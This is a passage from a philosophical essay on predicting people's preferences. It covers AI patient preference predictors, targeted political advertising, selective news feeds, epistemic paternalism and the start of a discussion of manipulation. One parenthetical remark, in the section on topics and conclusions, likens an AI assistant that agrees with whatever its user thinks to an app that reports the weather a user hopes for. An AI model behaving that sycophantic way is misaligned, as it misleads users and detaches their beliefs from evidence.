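### Predicting what a patient would choose

Unlike a voter, an unconscious patient can't be asked what he wants. Suppose Ruth's father has had a severe stroke, and his doctors need to know whether he would want to be resuscitated if his heart stopped. In many countries, the person deciding for him is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what he would have decided if he could, and a moral claim that this is what ought to happen. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker should instead choose whatever would be best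 for his overall well-being.

Ideally he would have left written instructions, known as an advance directive. Most people leave none, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out, and the instructions that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. So a relative usually has to guess what the patient would have wanted. Relatives guess wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025). Many also find the task very distressing, because they feel solely responsible for a decision about the life of someone they love.

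The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how their 2014 version would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about the treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate what he would probably choose. The film recommendation that Ruth got from Colin's and Farah's ratings relies on the same idea.

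In 2024 Brian Earp, with Rid, Wendler and others, proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, so that it could respond as the patient might have.

Sunstein's inequality supports the idea more strongly here than it does for books. The patient can't choose, so he loses no pleasure or learning, and the predictor saves his family effort. Without the predictor, a relative would have to guess, so its errors count against it only where it makes more of them than the relative would.

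### How accurate are the models?

Starke and Jox were among the critics of the personalised predictor, in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024). They then worked with colleagues on their own predictor, which used more conventional machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model had only demographic data, another had the sort of data in health records, and another had richer information about the person's preferences. All of them predicted better than the participants' own partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

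That is a small but real advantage over relatives. If relatives are wrong a third of the time, switching to a model that is right 70.6% of the time would prevent about 40 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. An accuracy figure also means little without knowing how common each answer is. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a model that predicts yes for everyone will be right 65% of the time. Two equally accurate predictors could also differ in how often they lead to resuscitating someone who didn't want it or letting someone die who did.

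Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, expect personalised language models to do much better. They cite a study in which models read two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and then predicted those people's answers to survey questions. They report an accuracy of about 85%, which they say would far exceed that of most relatives. But the 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that scores 85% on this measure matches about 68% of their answers, which is roughly how often relatives are right about treatment. The survey questions were also not medical. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, further objects that the models in that study had access to the interview as they answered, while the proposed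 predictor would have to learn from years of emails through training and would probably be less accurate.

People's preferences change, which limits how well any method can predict them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. (The article also says that relatives predict no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that they are right about two-thirds of the time on questions that are often yes-or-no.) A model that perfectly predicted what Ruth's father wanted two years ago might still be wrong about what he wants now.

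### Is a correct guess enough?

Some critics would object to even a very accurate predictor. They argue that a prediction from age and religion treats Ruth's father as a typical member of a group, while respect for his autonomy requires a decision based on his own values. The personalised version was meant to meet this objection, but Starke and Jox doubt that it can. They think respecting a patient means understanding the personal reasoning behind his wishes, and a language model might instead reproduce the most common opinion in its original training data.

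Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment is useful even without knowing his reasons. A model could also show the family evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live unable to speak, and they could judge how seriously to take it. The family and doctors would use the prediction as advice and remain responsible for the decision.

Marchegiani thinks such an email is a reason not to build the predictor. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family should read them with their date and context, because training a model on them loses the distinction between a considered view and a joke. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still answer in something like the patient's own voice, based on patterns among other people. It might conclude that he would refuse life support because people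 who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tend to. The family could not easily tell whether an answer came from the patient's own statements or from such patterns. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word.

Her argument is strongest when the patient once said something closely relevant to the decision. More often, he will have left only scattered remarks about independence, religion or his own father's death. The search tool could find these too, but a relative would still have to work out what they imply about a ventilator, and relatives guess wrong a third of the time. They may guess better with the remarks in front of them. A trial could compare the two tools on this.

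A patient might also not want a decision based on his own recorded words. Ruth's father might have said, while he was well, that he wanted doctors to use whichever method was right most often. Doctors who used a demographic model would then be carrying out his wishes, even if the model used only his age, his religion and where he lived. This would be Sunstein's choice not to choose, made in advance. Earp and colleagues likewise say that if a patient is known to have wanted the predictor, the presumption should be to use it. But few people have considered the question, and a patient's silence doesn't show that he wanted doctors to rely on statistics.

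People also disagree about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that it should aim at the patient's deeper values rather than the choice he would actually have made. A man with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an injection that he would, on reflection, have wanted to accept. They think the predictor should recommend the injection. The same difference separates what Ruth clicks from what she would endorse, but far more is at stake here. Researchers measure accuracy against what people say they would choose, so a predictor that overruled people's fears would score lower for doing what Earp and colleagues want. Somebody would also have to decide which of a patient's refusals came from fear and which from conviction.

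*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions in best-interests decisions as well. A predicted preference would be one consideration among several in those decisions, so an error in it would matter less.

The proposal that fits best with active choosing is to use the predictor while the patient can still decide. Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that it could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. This would spare Ruth's father most of the effort of completing a long and gloomy form, and the decision would still be his. It is less clear that the directive would change his treatment. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life.

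## The view that prediction is welcome where only the chooser is affected

The calculation that made automatic voting look worthwhile included only Ruth's own gains and losses, so it put the cost of a wrong vote at 5p. But suppose the result matters as much to each of 70,000 other people as it does to Ruth, and the same result is better for all of them. A wrong vote then costs about £3,500, and a 5% chance of one costs £175, far more than the £10 that automatic voting saves. The figures for soap don't change, because her choice of soap doesn't affect anyone else.

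Another possible explanation of Ruth's reactions is that people welcome prediction for films and soap because only the chooser lives with the result, and object to it in politics because everyone does.

### Elster's argument

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster developed this contrast into an argument about democracy. He was criticising social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' rankings of options into a single group ranking. The theory takes people's wants as given, which Elster thinks is acceptable for most shopping but not for politics.

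He starts from consumer sovereignty, the principle that sellers should supply what buyers want without judging those wants. He accepts it only to the extent that the buyer's choice affects nobody else. If Ruth picks a dull film, for example, only she has to watch it.

A citizen's choice also affects other people. If Ruth votes for a party that cuts hospital budgets, strangers will wait longer for their operations. Her wants may also be defective. Some wants have a bad origin, like those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Others have bad content, such as spite. Ruth's defective wants are her own business while she alone bears the consequences, but other people can legitimately object once those wants help decide how they live. Elster concludes that citizens are not sovereign in the way consumers are, and that people should argue publicly about political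 wants before anyone counts them.

He hopes that argument will also improve those wants. Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he points out that to defend a policy in public debate, a person has to claim that it serves people generally, not just that it suits her. If she says so for long enough, she may come to mean it.

An economist could reply that an election already takes other people into account, since they vote too. Elster partly agrees. A voting rule might be enough if the worst people did was dump garbage in each other's backyards. But it wouldn't stop them from leaving the garbage to future generations, who have no vote, and it wouldn't determine how to share things fairly. In a debate, somebody can at least speak for people not yet born, although the others may not listen.

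### Citizens as customers

Elster wrote before the web, but his argument applies readily to a feed that ranks political posts by predicted engagement. The feed gives Ruth more of what she already wants, as a shop would, without exposing those wants to anyone who might challenge them.

Suppose Ruth's brother gave up on owning a home years ago and stopped reading about housing. His feed correctly predicts that he won't click on stories about it, and a political party with similar data sees no point in raising the issue with him. But he lost interest because a home seemed out of reach, like the fox with the grapes, and other people who need homes have lost a possible ally.

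Sunstein has made a similar case about the internet since its early years. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) calls consumer sovereignty a worthy ideal for many purposes but a poor one for communications. He thinks a democracy needs people to encounter topics and opinions they didn't choose in advance, and to share some experiences. A city newspaper provides both almost by accident, because a reader looking for the football scores passes a story about the minimum wage. In *Republic.com 2.0*, Sunstein (2007) extends the criticism to prediction. Software that works on the rule "if you like X, you will like Y" would direct readers of one liberal columnist to another.

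Rosen's *Democratic Time*, a reply to Sunstein, describes a contest between consumer sovereignty and "political sovereignty". Under political sovereignty, authority belongs to what the public decides after exchanging information and arguments, and a tally of private wants isn't enough. Sunstein has gone further and argued that a democratic government may sometimes try to change what its citizens want. Ferejohn (1993), in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, raises the obvious worry that officials who try this will usually get it wrong. He adds that this is no particular reason to leave the job to markets, which also shape what people want.

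Sunstein supports his fears with an experiment in Colorado. He and his colleagues brought together liberals in Boulder and, separately, conservatives in Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards both groups gave more extreme answers in private than they had before, and the members of each group agreed with one another more. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when people hear only their own side. But the researchers created that situation by screening people for their politics, so the experiment doesn't show how often a feed creates it.

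Michael Schudson, a historian of journalism, doubts that the media matter so much. He argues in *Shaking Hands* that Americans have plenty in common from school, holidays, sport and illness, whatever they read. That may answer Sunstein's worry about shared experience, but people can go to the same school and still never hear the case against their own opinions.

### Messages that nobody else can answer

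Ruth's political advertisement raises a further problem, because almost nobody outside its target group sees it. Axios' *How online ad targeting weaponizes political misinformation* (2019) quotes Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, who wrote that a good way to sell deodorant is not necessarily a safe way to sell candidates. She argued that campaigns can pick out susceptible people and mislead them with little risk, because the general public never sees the message. According to openparliament.ca, the law professor Michael Pal likewise told Canadian members of parliament that he was less bothered by the use of search terms to sell shoes than by their use in political advertising. He said a party that wanted to stir up racism couldn't do it in an advertisement during *Hockey Night in Canada*, because everyone would see it and somebody would call the party out.

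The problem can arise even when a party is honest. Ruth's party could promise her shorter hospital waits and promise her neighbour cheaper fuel, and mean both. If they saw both promises, one of them might ask how the party planned to pay for everything. Ruth and her neighbour can watch different films, but they will have the same government, and *What Deliberative Democracy Means* explains that people who want to impose a decision on others owe them reasons they can understand, given in public. Separate messages make it easy to avoid giving those reasons.

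Defenders of targeting reply that campaigns have always done it. Reason (2019) points out that Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign advertised on Christian radio that he had signed a law defining marriage as between a man and a woman. His opponents could have tuned in, though, so direct mail is a closer precedent, because a letter to parents of schoolchildren might never reach a rival party. Online advertisements differ from letters in degree, since software makes it cheap to produce many versions and aim them precisely.

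A public archive of every version of an advertisement would let rivals and journalists see what a party was telling people, and EU rules on political advertising include transparency requirements of this kind. But a rival who found a misleading advertisement there would still have to reach the people who saw it. Without targeting of her own, she might have to pay to reach everybody.

Small campaigns face the same difficulty. Baiocco (2021), in *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy*, argues that targeting lets them find a receptive audience without wasting money on everyone else, and that a ban would favour the wealthy. The Washington Examiner quotes the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis, who says that without targeting only billionaires and their favourites could afford to advertise. This is a serious objection, because a debate that only the rich can afford to join isn't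 open to the public either. But it mainly supports using prediction to find people who might be interested. A small campaign could do that and still show them all the same message, where anyone could read it. (How much tailored messages change votes is a separate question, and if they hardly do, all of this matters less.)

### Politics as a market

Some economists would say that Elster expects too much of politics. Public choice theory, as Gordon Tullock defines it in a passage quoted on Econlib, assumes that voters, politicians and officials are mainly self-interested. *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?* (Boudreaux 1996) reviews Donald Wittman's optimistic argument that competition for votes works about as well as competition for customers. On this view, voters reward a politician who discovers an unmet demand among them, as customers reward a business that finds a gap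 in the market, so a party that predicts what Ruth wants is doing its job.

Boudreaux, like most public choice economists, disagrees. A shopper chooses each item she buys, but a voter has to choose between a few packages that other people have put together, each covering thousands of issues. An American can cast at most nine votes for national office in six years, and has to use those few votes to express an opinion on everything from abortion to sugar subsidies.

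This is a good argument for political prediction. A party that could estimate Ruth's opinion on each issue would learn far more than it does from her vote. Elster could reply that the party would only have a more detailed record of wants she had never had to defend.

Public choice theory also gives a reason to doubt that record's quality. The economist James Buchanan wrote in 1954 (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2014) that the market puts the responsibility for a decision squarely on the person choosing. Bennett's *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics* (2020) summarises the modern version, known as rational ignorance. Voters have little reason to study a question because a single vote almost never decides the outcome, whereas buyers get what they choose. Ruth soon finds out if she was wrong about a film, but she may hold a mistaken opinion about hospital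 funding all her life with little effect on her own life. A system that predicts that opinion perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

Bennett argues that even efficient markets leave some decisions to politics. Suppose three large power stations can produce the same electricity as ten small ones for 20% less. Competition between ten owners would keep prices down, while three owners would have lower costs but might overcharge. People will disagree about which arrangement to prefer, because each is efficient in one way and wasteful in another. Predicting every household's demand for electricity would not settle that disagreement.

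### Selfish votes and public-spirited shopping

Schudson (2007), in *Citizens, Consumers, and the Good Society*, attacks the contrast on different grounds, arguing that it is a mistake to suppose people are selfish when they shop and public-spirited when they vote. Shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee, and many boycotted grapes to support farm workers. In the 1760s American colonists signed public pledges not to buy British goods, which drew in people with no interest in political theory. Voters also respond to self-interested appeals, such as promises of lower taxes and "a chicken in every pot". Some political activists are worse than selfish, like the members of the White Citizens' Councils, which defended racial segregation.

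This is a good answer to people who look down on shoppers, but Elster's argument is about the consequences of a choice, whatever its motive. If Ruth votes selfishly, her fellow citizens have more reason to want her to defend her choice in public. Because Elster accepts consumer sovereignty only "to the extent that" a purchase affects the buyer alone, he can agree that buying coffee is partly a political act. Schudson himself accepts that citizenship is more likely than shopping to raise questions about the fair distribution of resources.

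His examples do count against a cruder version of the view, that serving people's existing wants always means serving selfish ones. A shop that learns Ruth buys fair-trade coffee will show her more of it.

### When discussion goes wrong

Elster also has doubts about public debate. People with time for it tend to be privileged, and some of them care more about power than about the issues. A group can talk itself into a worse opinion than its members would have reached separately, because their private errors might partly have cancelled out, while errors they pick up from one another all go in the same direction. People also follow the majority, or persuade themselves that whatever benefits them benefits everyone. And since time is short, they will usually have to vote anyway. Elster raises these objections to strengthen the ideal. He still thinks argument should be at the centre of politics,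 but concludes that a lot depends on how people organise it.

Software that compares people's opinions can help with that. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) describes Polis, a platform that groups participants by which statements they agree with, then highlights statements supported across groups. Polis starts with data much like the table of film ratings that led to Ruth's road movie. The film service used its table to find more of what Ruth liked, while Polis looks for what she and her opponents might both accept. Participants do have to trust whoever runs the grouping.

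Large debates also produce more contributions than anyone can read. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used data from real discussions to test ways of choosing which ones to show. Rules designed to protect sizeable minorities made the selection much more representative, while still covering the range of opinion reasonably well. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) similarly describes a news recommender for deliberative democracy that would present different opinions and values to help people reach agreement. Prediction in politics is therefore compatible with Elster's view, unless it is used only to give people what they already want.

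Such a service can become paternalistic. Elster asks whether requiring citizens to take part in political discussion would be unwarranted interference, and Ruth might reasonably resent a feed that kept interrupting her gardening videos with arguments for a land tax.

### Polluting purchases and private reading

Many purchases affect people other than the buyer. Suppose a flight costs £60, is worth £80 to Ruth, and does £40 of damage to others through pollution. A travel site correctly predicts that she will buy it. She gains £20 and other people lose £40, so by Elster's test they can object. Yet large majorities accept personalised shopping, and there is little sign that they make an exception for flights, although the surveys didn't cover this.

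A defender of the view could say that the problem is the flight's price. With a £40 tax, the flight would cost £100, Ruth would no longer want it, and an accurate system would stop suggesting it. Nobody can tax a vote in this way, so politics would still be different. But the view implies that recommending the flight is objectionable until such a tax exists. If most people don't mind the recommendation, either they are overlooking a real wrong or something other than harm to third parties explains their attitudes.

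Political reading is harder to classify. Suppose Ruth follows an election in Brazil, where she can't vote, and her feed selects reports that favor the side she likes. Her reading has practically no effect on Brazilians, so the view would welcome prediction here, as it does for films. But she would still have been misled, and could complain about that just as she could if the news were about her own country. A defender of the view might reply that her reading will eventually influence how she votes at home and what she tells her friends. But films do that too, so if every indirect influence counts, the view would also rule out film recommendations.

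The view also permits too much harm to the chooser. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (2025) argues that algorithmic marketing manipulates what people buy, and recommends budgeting as a defence against impulse spending. If a shop predicts when a customer will be least able to resist, and she spends her rent money as a result, she has a strong complaint, though she may be the only person worse off. The view also cannot explain why Sunstein's students approved of automatic purchases of soap but not of books, since both affect mainly the buyer.

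The view has trouble even with the advertisement about hospital waits. Elster's argument gives Ruth's neighbour a reason to object to it, because it may affect a vote that affects him, and he had no chance to answer it. Ruth has the same reason to object to his advertisement about fuel. But she would be angry about her own advertisement, and about how the party worked out what to say to her.

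## The view that beliefs must answer to evidence and wants need not

Ruth's feed could mislead her about the Brazilian election, even though her reading affects nobody there. A film picked to suit her tastes does her no such harm. Some philosophers would say this is because beliefs and wants go wrong in different ways.

### The shopper and the detective

In 1957 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose tea is on one of their lists, but the basket contains coffee instead. If it is the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he did, according to a passage from Anscombe quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). He can correct it by going back for tea. If it is the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, and the detective has to cross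 out "tea".

Philosophers call this difference between beliefs and wants a difference in direction of fit. If Ruth wants short hospital waits and the waits are long, nothing is wrong with her want, and perhaps somebody should change the hospitals. If she believes the waits are short when they are long, she should change her belief.

This distinction is hard to turn into a definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when a person has an experience that suggests it is false, while a want tends to last and to move the person to act. Sobel and Copp offer two counterexamples: Fred, who sees enormous black clouds and remains sure it won't rain, and Sue, who sincerely supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing. They conclude that direction of fit can't define beliefs and wants. But they agree that different standards apply to the two, which is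 all that the explanation of Ruth's reactions requires. Rain would show that Fred was wrong, but no result could show that Sue's support was incorrect, even though she is fickle.

### Why nobody can simply decide to believe

Ruth can decide to watch the road movie because it would be pleasant, but she can't decide to believe that hospital waits have fallen because the belief would be pleasant. In "Deciding to Believe", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this is more than a quirk of human psychology, like our inability to blush on command. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout, explains his reasoning as follows. If Ruth could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know that. But regarding something as her belief means taking it to be true, which she can't do while knowing that she acquired it without regard to the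 truth.

Jonathan Bennett answered with an imaginary community called Credam. Its members can will themselves to believe something when the belief would be good to have, and they then forget doing so. If somebody later tells a Credamite how she got the belief, she either rejects the evidence or loses the belief.

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, accepts that the Credamite example defeats Williams's argument as he gave it, but she thinks his conclusion is right. She distinguishes reasons that bear on whether something is true from reasons that bear on whether it would be good to believe it. Suppose a woman will die unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is innocent, and she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence. But that reason can convince her only that the belief would be useful, and she can still think the butler did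 it.

Ruth's main reason for watching a film is that she would enjoy it, so an accurate prediction that she would enjoy it gives her a good reason to watch. To believe that hospital waits have fallen, she needs evidence that they have, and a prediction that she would like to believe it is not such evidence. Giving Ruth what she would like to have can therefore serve her, but if she is given what she would like to believe, her belief doesn't depend on the facts, even if it happens to be true.

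A feed can do this to Ruth, although she can't do it to herself. The Credamites have to forget where their beliefs came from, whereas Ruth never saw how the feed chose what to show her. Finding out would affect her much as it affects them. If she learns that the streaming service suggested the road movie because she would probably like it, she has a reason to watch it. But if she learns that the feed chose the news about falling waits on the same basis, she has a reason to doubt what she concluded from it.

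### A hundred true reports

Suppose 100 hospitals have tried a new booking scheme, and journalists have written one accurate report on each. Waits fell at 50 hospitals and rose at the other 50. Ruth favours the scheme, so a system that ranks reports by their predicted appeal to her shows her ten, nine of them about hospitals where waits fell.

Before reading, Ruth thought the scheme was equally likely to have worked at 50 of the hospitals or at 90. The table shows how likely she was to see exactly nine successes in each case, and how confident seeing them should make her that the true number is 90.

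| How the ten reports reached her | Chance of nine successes if 50 worked | Chance of nine successes if 90 worked | Confidence in 90 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.7% | 41% | 98% |
| Chosen for appeal | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If she treats the ten as a fair sample, she will use the top row. Nine successes are about 56 times as likely if 90 hospitals succeeded, so she goes from undecided to nearly certain. She is wrong, even though every report she read was true and her arithmetic was correct.

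She should have used the bottom row. The system would have found nine pleasing reports for her whether 50 or 90 hospitals had succeeded, so she can't learn from her feed which is true. Reading the ten reports more carefully wouldn't help, since nothing is wrong with any of them. If she knew how the system chose the reports, she could avoid overconfidence, but she still wouldn't know how well the scheme had worked.

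The same selection does no harm with films. If a catalogue holds 50 road movies and 50 courtroom dramas, nine of the top ten films recommended to Ruth might be road movies. That would mislead her only if she wanted to know what share of films are road movies.

Castro, Pham and Rubel, in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, class highly personalised news feeds as "epistemic bubbles", structures that leave out relevant sources of information, and say that many people enclose themselves in one unwittingly. (How strongly real feeds select, and how far readers' beliefs shift as a result, is a matter for experiments.)

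### Steering people towards the truth

Epistemic autonomy means forming one's beliefs by assessing evidence and sources for oneself. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, points out that autonomous people can still listen to others, as long as they weigh up what they hear for themselves. Ruth weighed up everything she read, but the choice of reports had largely settled her conclusion before she started. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial power over what others believe. Its example is a dog owner who can keep her dog's name secret without lying, by withholding the evidence and discouraging other people from sharing it.

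Someone might use this power for Ruth's benefit. Suppose the scheme does work at 90 hospitals, and an editor who knows that Ruth overreacts to hospital horror stories leaves out the ten failures so that she will reach the right conclusion. This is epistemic paternalism. Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, tentatively defines it as intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without her consent, for her own epistemic good, which includes true beliefs and knowledge.

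The standard example comes from Alvin Goldman, who introduced the topic in 1991. A judge keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, quotes the principle the judge breaks, which is roughly that anyone who controls the evidence for another person's decision should supply everything relevant that is easy to supply. Goldman thinks people may sometimes break it to help others reach the truth. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends such interference on the grounds that people overrate their own reasoning. They don't see why they should use the reasoning aids they would recommend to others, so voluntary aids won't work well.

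Jackson argues that even the order in which people receive evidence can be a form of interference, because it often affects what they conclude. By that standard, a ranked feed could easily interfere with its readers' inquiries. But a company that ranks posts to keep readers scrolling can't justify the interference as a paternalist would, because it isn't trying to improve their beliefs.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) defends a gentler kind of steering, in which a correction comes from a source its audience is likely to trust. He cites research in which Republican sources successfully corrected myths about Barack Obama's health reforms among both liberals and conservatives. Levy argues that choosing such a source is a nudge but doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, because it is sensible to trust a speaker who shares your outlook or who admits something that hurts their own side.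 If he is right, prediction could support epistemic autonomy, since a system that knew Ruth's politics could find a source whose evidence she would take seriously.

In *Nudges to reason*, a reply to a critic, Levy (2017) allows at most that these nudges may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways. A party that discovers Ruth trusts nurses could, for instance, find a nurse to tell her something false. Her trust in nurses would be as sensible as before, but the party would be exploiting it.

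Breakey would condemn some steering even when it leads to the truth. In his example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her position, but she keeps quiet about them because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Even if everything she says is true, including her conclusion, Breakey thinks she has manipulated Bob. Bob wanted to judge on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and her strategy works only if he doesn't know about it. He can't protect himself by calming down and thinking harder, because she has withheld some of that evidence. His new belief is also fragile, since he may abandon it and stop trusting Anna if he later learns the missing facts.

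Breakey accepts what the judge does, since jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them and presumably accept this because they want the right verdict. He objects to treating people this way when they don't expect it. He also rejects Ahlstrom-Vij's view that these beliefs matter only as means to something else, arguing that many people value working things out for themselves.

Joshi sets autonomy aside and argues that withholding evidence can easily backfire even if true beliefs are all that matter. In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants Peacock to believe it too. A witness saw Scarlett, whose divorce from Green was bitter, leaving the mansion that evening. Mustard doesn't tell Peacock this because he expects her to give it too much weight. But Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has large gambling debts. Had he told her, she would have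 worked out that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud. To withhold the fact safely, Mustard would have had to know a great deal about what else Peacock knew.

A company with ten years of Ruth's data may not be better placed than Mustard, because those data mostly record what she has clicked on and bought, and include little about what she has learned from her job or her sister.

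### Wants can go wrong too

A critic could accept this account of beliefs and still deny that wants are so different. The fox with the sour grapes has an adaptive preference, a want formed by adjusting to the options that seem open. Elster lists other suspect origins, such as wanting something because it is forbidden or because everyone else has it. He writes that "autonomy is for desires what judgment is for belief", meaning that people can form wants badly, just as they can beliefs.

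A woman who could find only night shifts for years might stop wanting daytime work. A job site that predicts she will ignore daytime jobs might then show her more night shifts, even after suitable daytime jobs appear nearby. The prediction would be accurate, but it wouldn't do her much good.

This defeats the claim that giving people what they want always serves them, so a defender of the view should drop that claim and keep a narrower contrast. A job's appeal gives the woman some reason to take it, though a weaker one given how she came to want it, whereas a belief's appeal gives her no reason to think it true. Adaptive preferences are also harder to identify than false beliefs. A man of fifty who no longer wants to be a professional footballer has adjusted to his options too, and he is probably better off for it. Elster admits that he can't say in positive terms what makes a want autonomous,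 but anyone with the hospital's records can check whether Ruth's belief about waiting times is true.

Another problem is that most wants rest on beliefs. Ruth wants a certain brand of dishwasher tablets because she thinks it gets glasses clean. If the shop picked reviews the way her feed picked reports, and nine of the ten it showed her were glowing when buyers were evenly split, she would be as wrong about the tablets as she was about the booking scheme.

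The defender can agree, and say that shopping, like news, involves both taste and evidence. On this view, a shop may use its predictions to decide which tablets to show first, but not which customers find out that the tablets scratch glass. That seems right, but it makes the surveys harder to explain. In 2019 people accepted personalised shopping about as readily as personalised films, although shoppers depend on factual claims much more than film viewers do. Perhaps people expect to catch mistakes about products, since Ruth will notice scratched glasses within weeks but may never discover that she was wrong about hospital waits.

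### Every editor selects

Choosing what to read is also partly a matter of taste. No evidence could show that Ruth ought to read about hospitals rather than about gardening this morning. Nobody can read everything, and newspaper editors have always left out most of what happened, choosing what to print partly by guessing what would sell. If selecting among true reports is wrong, these editors seem to do wrong every day.

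Joshi replies that ordinary summarising doesn't interfere with anyone's inquiry. A person who summarises a study leaves out nearly all of it, but her readers can still make up their own minds if what remains is representative of the evidence. Breakey likewise doesn't blame a writer who puts her strongest points first or runs out of space. But he thinks this excuse is weaker in long or repeated exchanges, and Ruth opens her feed every day. He also counts deliberately burying a fact in the fine print as suppression, and a post ranked four-hundredth in Ruth's feed is at least as well hidden.

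Readers' expectations also matter. On Breakey's account, leaving out the other side isn't manipulation if the audience has a compelling reason to expect the omission. Someone who subscribes to a socialist weekly knows its slant. Ruth has much less warning, because her feed looks like the day's news and its slant depends on her own past clicks.

A representative summary is hard to write because it must reflect the strength of the evidence rather than give both sides equal space. If waits had fallen at 97 of the 100 hospitals, ten reports chosen at random would include no failures about 73% of the time. An editor who insisted on five successes and five failures would mislead Ruth about as badly as the feed did. Counting reports isn't enough either, because one large trial can outweigh fifty anecdotes. Somebody has to judge how strong the evidence is, and readers will distrust the summary if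 they distrust that person.

### Topics and conclusions

The most defensible version of the view distinguishes between predicting which topics interest a reader and predicting which conclusions please her. For example, a system could predict that a reader cares about hospitals and not football, then show her five reports of hospitals succeeding and five of hospitals failing. It would use the prediction only to choose the topic, without favoring the conclusions she would like.

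This version can explain why people were more comfortable with automatic selection for weather than for anything else in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, although a forecast is entirely factual. A weather app predicts which town Ruth wants to know about. Nobody would want an app that predicted how much sunshine she was hoping for and reported that. (An AI assistant that agrees with whatever its user thinks is uncomfortably close to such an app.)

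The two kinds of prediction are hard to separate in practice. Ruth may click on a story because it is about hospitals or because it is good news about hospitals, and a model that estimates clicks combines both reasons in one score. To separate them, a company could use her data to choose topics, then use a rule that ignores her opinions to choose the reports on each topic.

Even then, a selection of topics can suggest a conclusion. If Ruth always finishes stories about burglaries, and they grow to fill half her feed, she may start to think that burglary is common, although nobody chose any story for the conclusion it supported. Occasional crime statistics would help only if she read them. Predicting topics is therefore safer than predicting conclusions, but it can still distort people's beliefs.

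The distinction explains Ruth's unease about her news feed better than it explains her anger about the advertisement. The party predicted that she was worried about hospital waits, and what it told her about them may have been true and even representative. She also had some warning, since, as Breakey notes, people expect politicians to argue for their own side. If she still has a complaint, it must be that the party used her worry to get her vote.

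## The view that the wrong lies in manipulation

Politicians have always talked to people about their worries. If a candidate on Ruth's doorstep asked what was bothering her and then talked about hospitals for five minutes, she would probably think well of him. So if the party's advertisement wronged her, the wrong may lie in how it influenced her. On this view, manipulating someone is wrong whatever the subject, and people object to prediction more in politics than in films because they expect more manipulation in politics.

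Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, nor rational persuasion, which gives her reasons to weigh, but they agree on little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sets out the main definitions, and each fits some familiar case poorly.

### Rival definitions

On one old view, a manipulator bypasses her target's reason. This fits the popular picture of subliminal advertising, in which "Drink Coke" flashes by unnoticed and the audience goes out and buys Coke, though real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that. But someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a good deal, so the definition leaves out much everyday manipulation. If we loosen it to cover any non-rational influence, it counts wearing a suit to an interview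 and graphic warnings about smoking as manipulation. Massimo Renzo offers a subtler version, in which the manipulator uses a person's reasoning but interferes with it, so that the person fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Philosophers recognise many kinds of reasons, though, and definitions like Renzo's are hard to assess until we know which kind matters.

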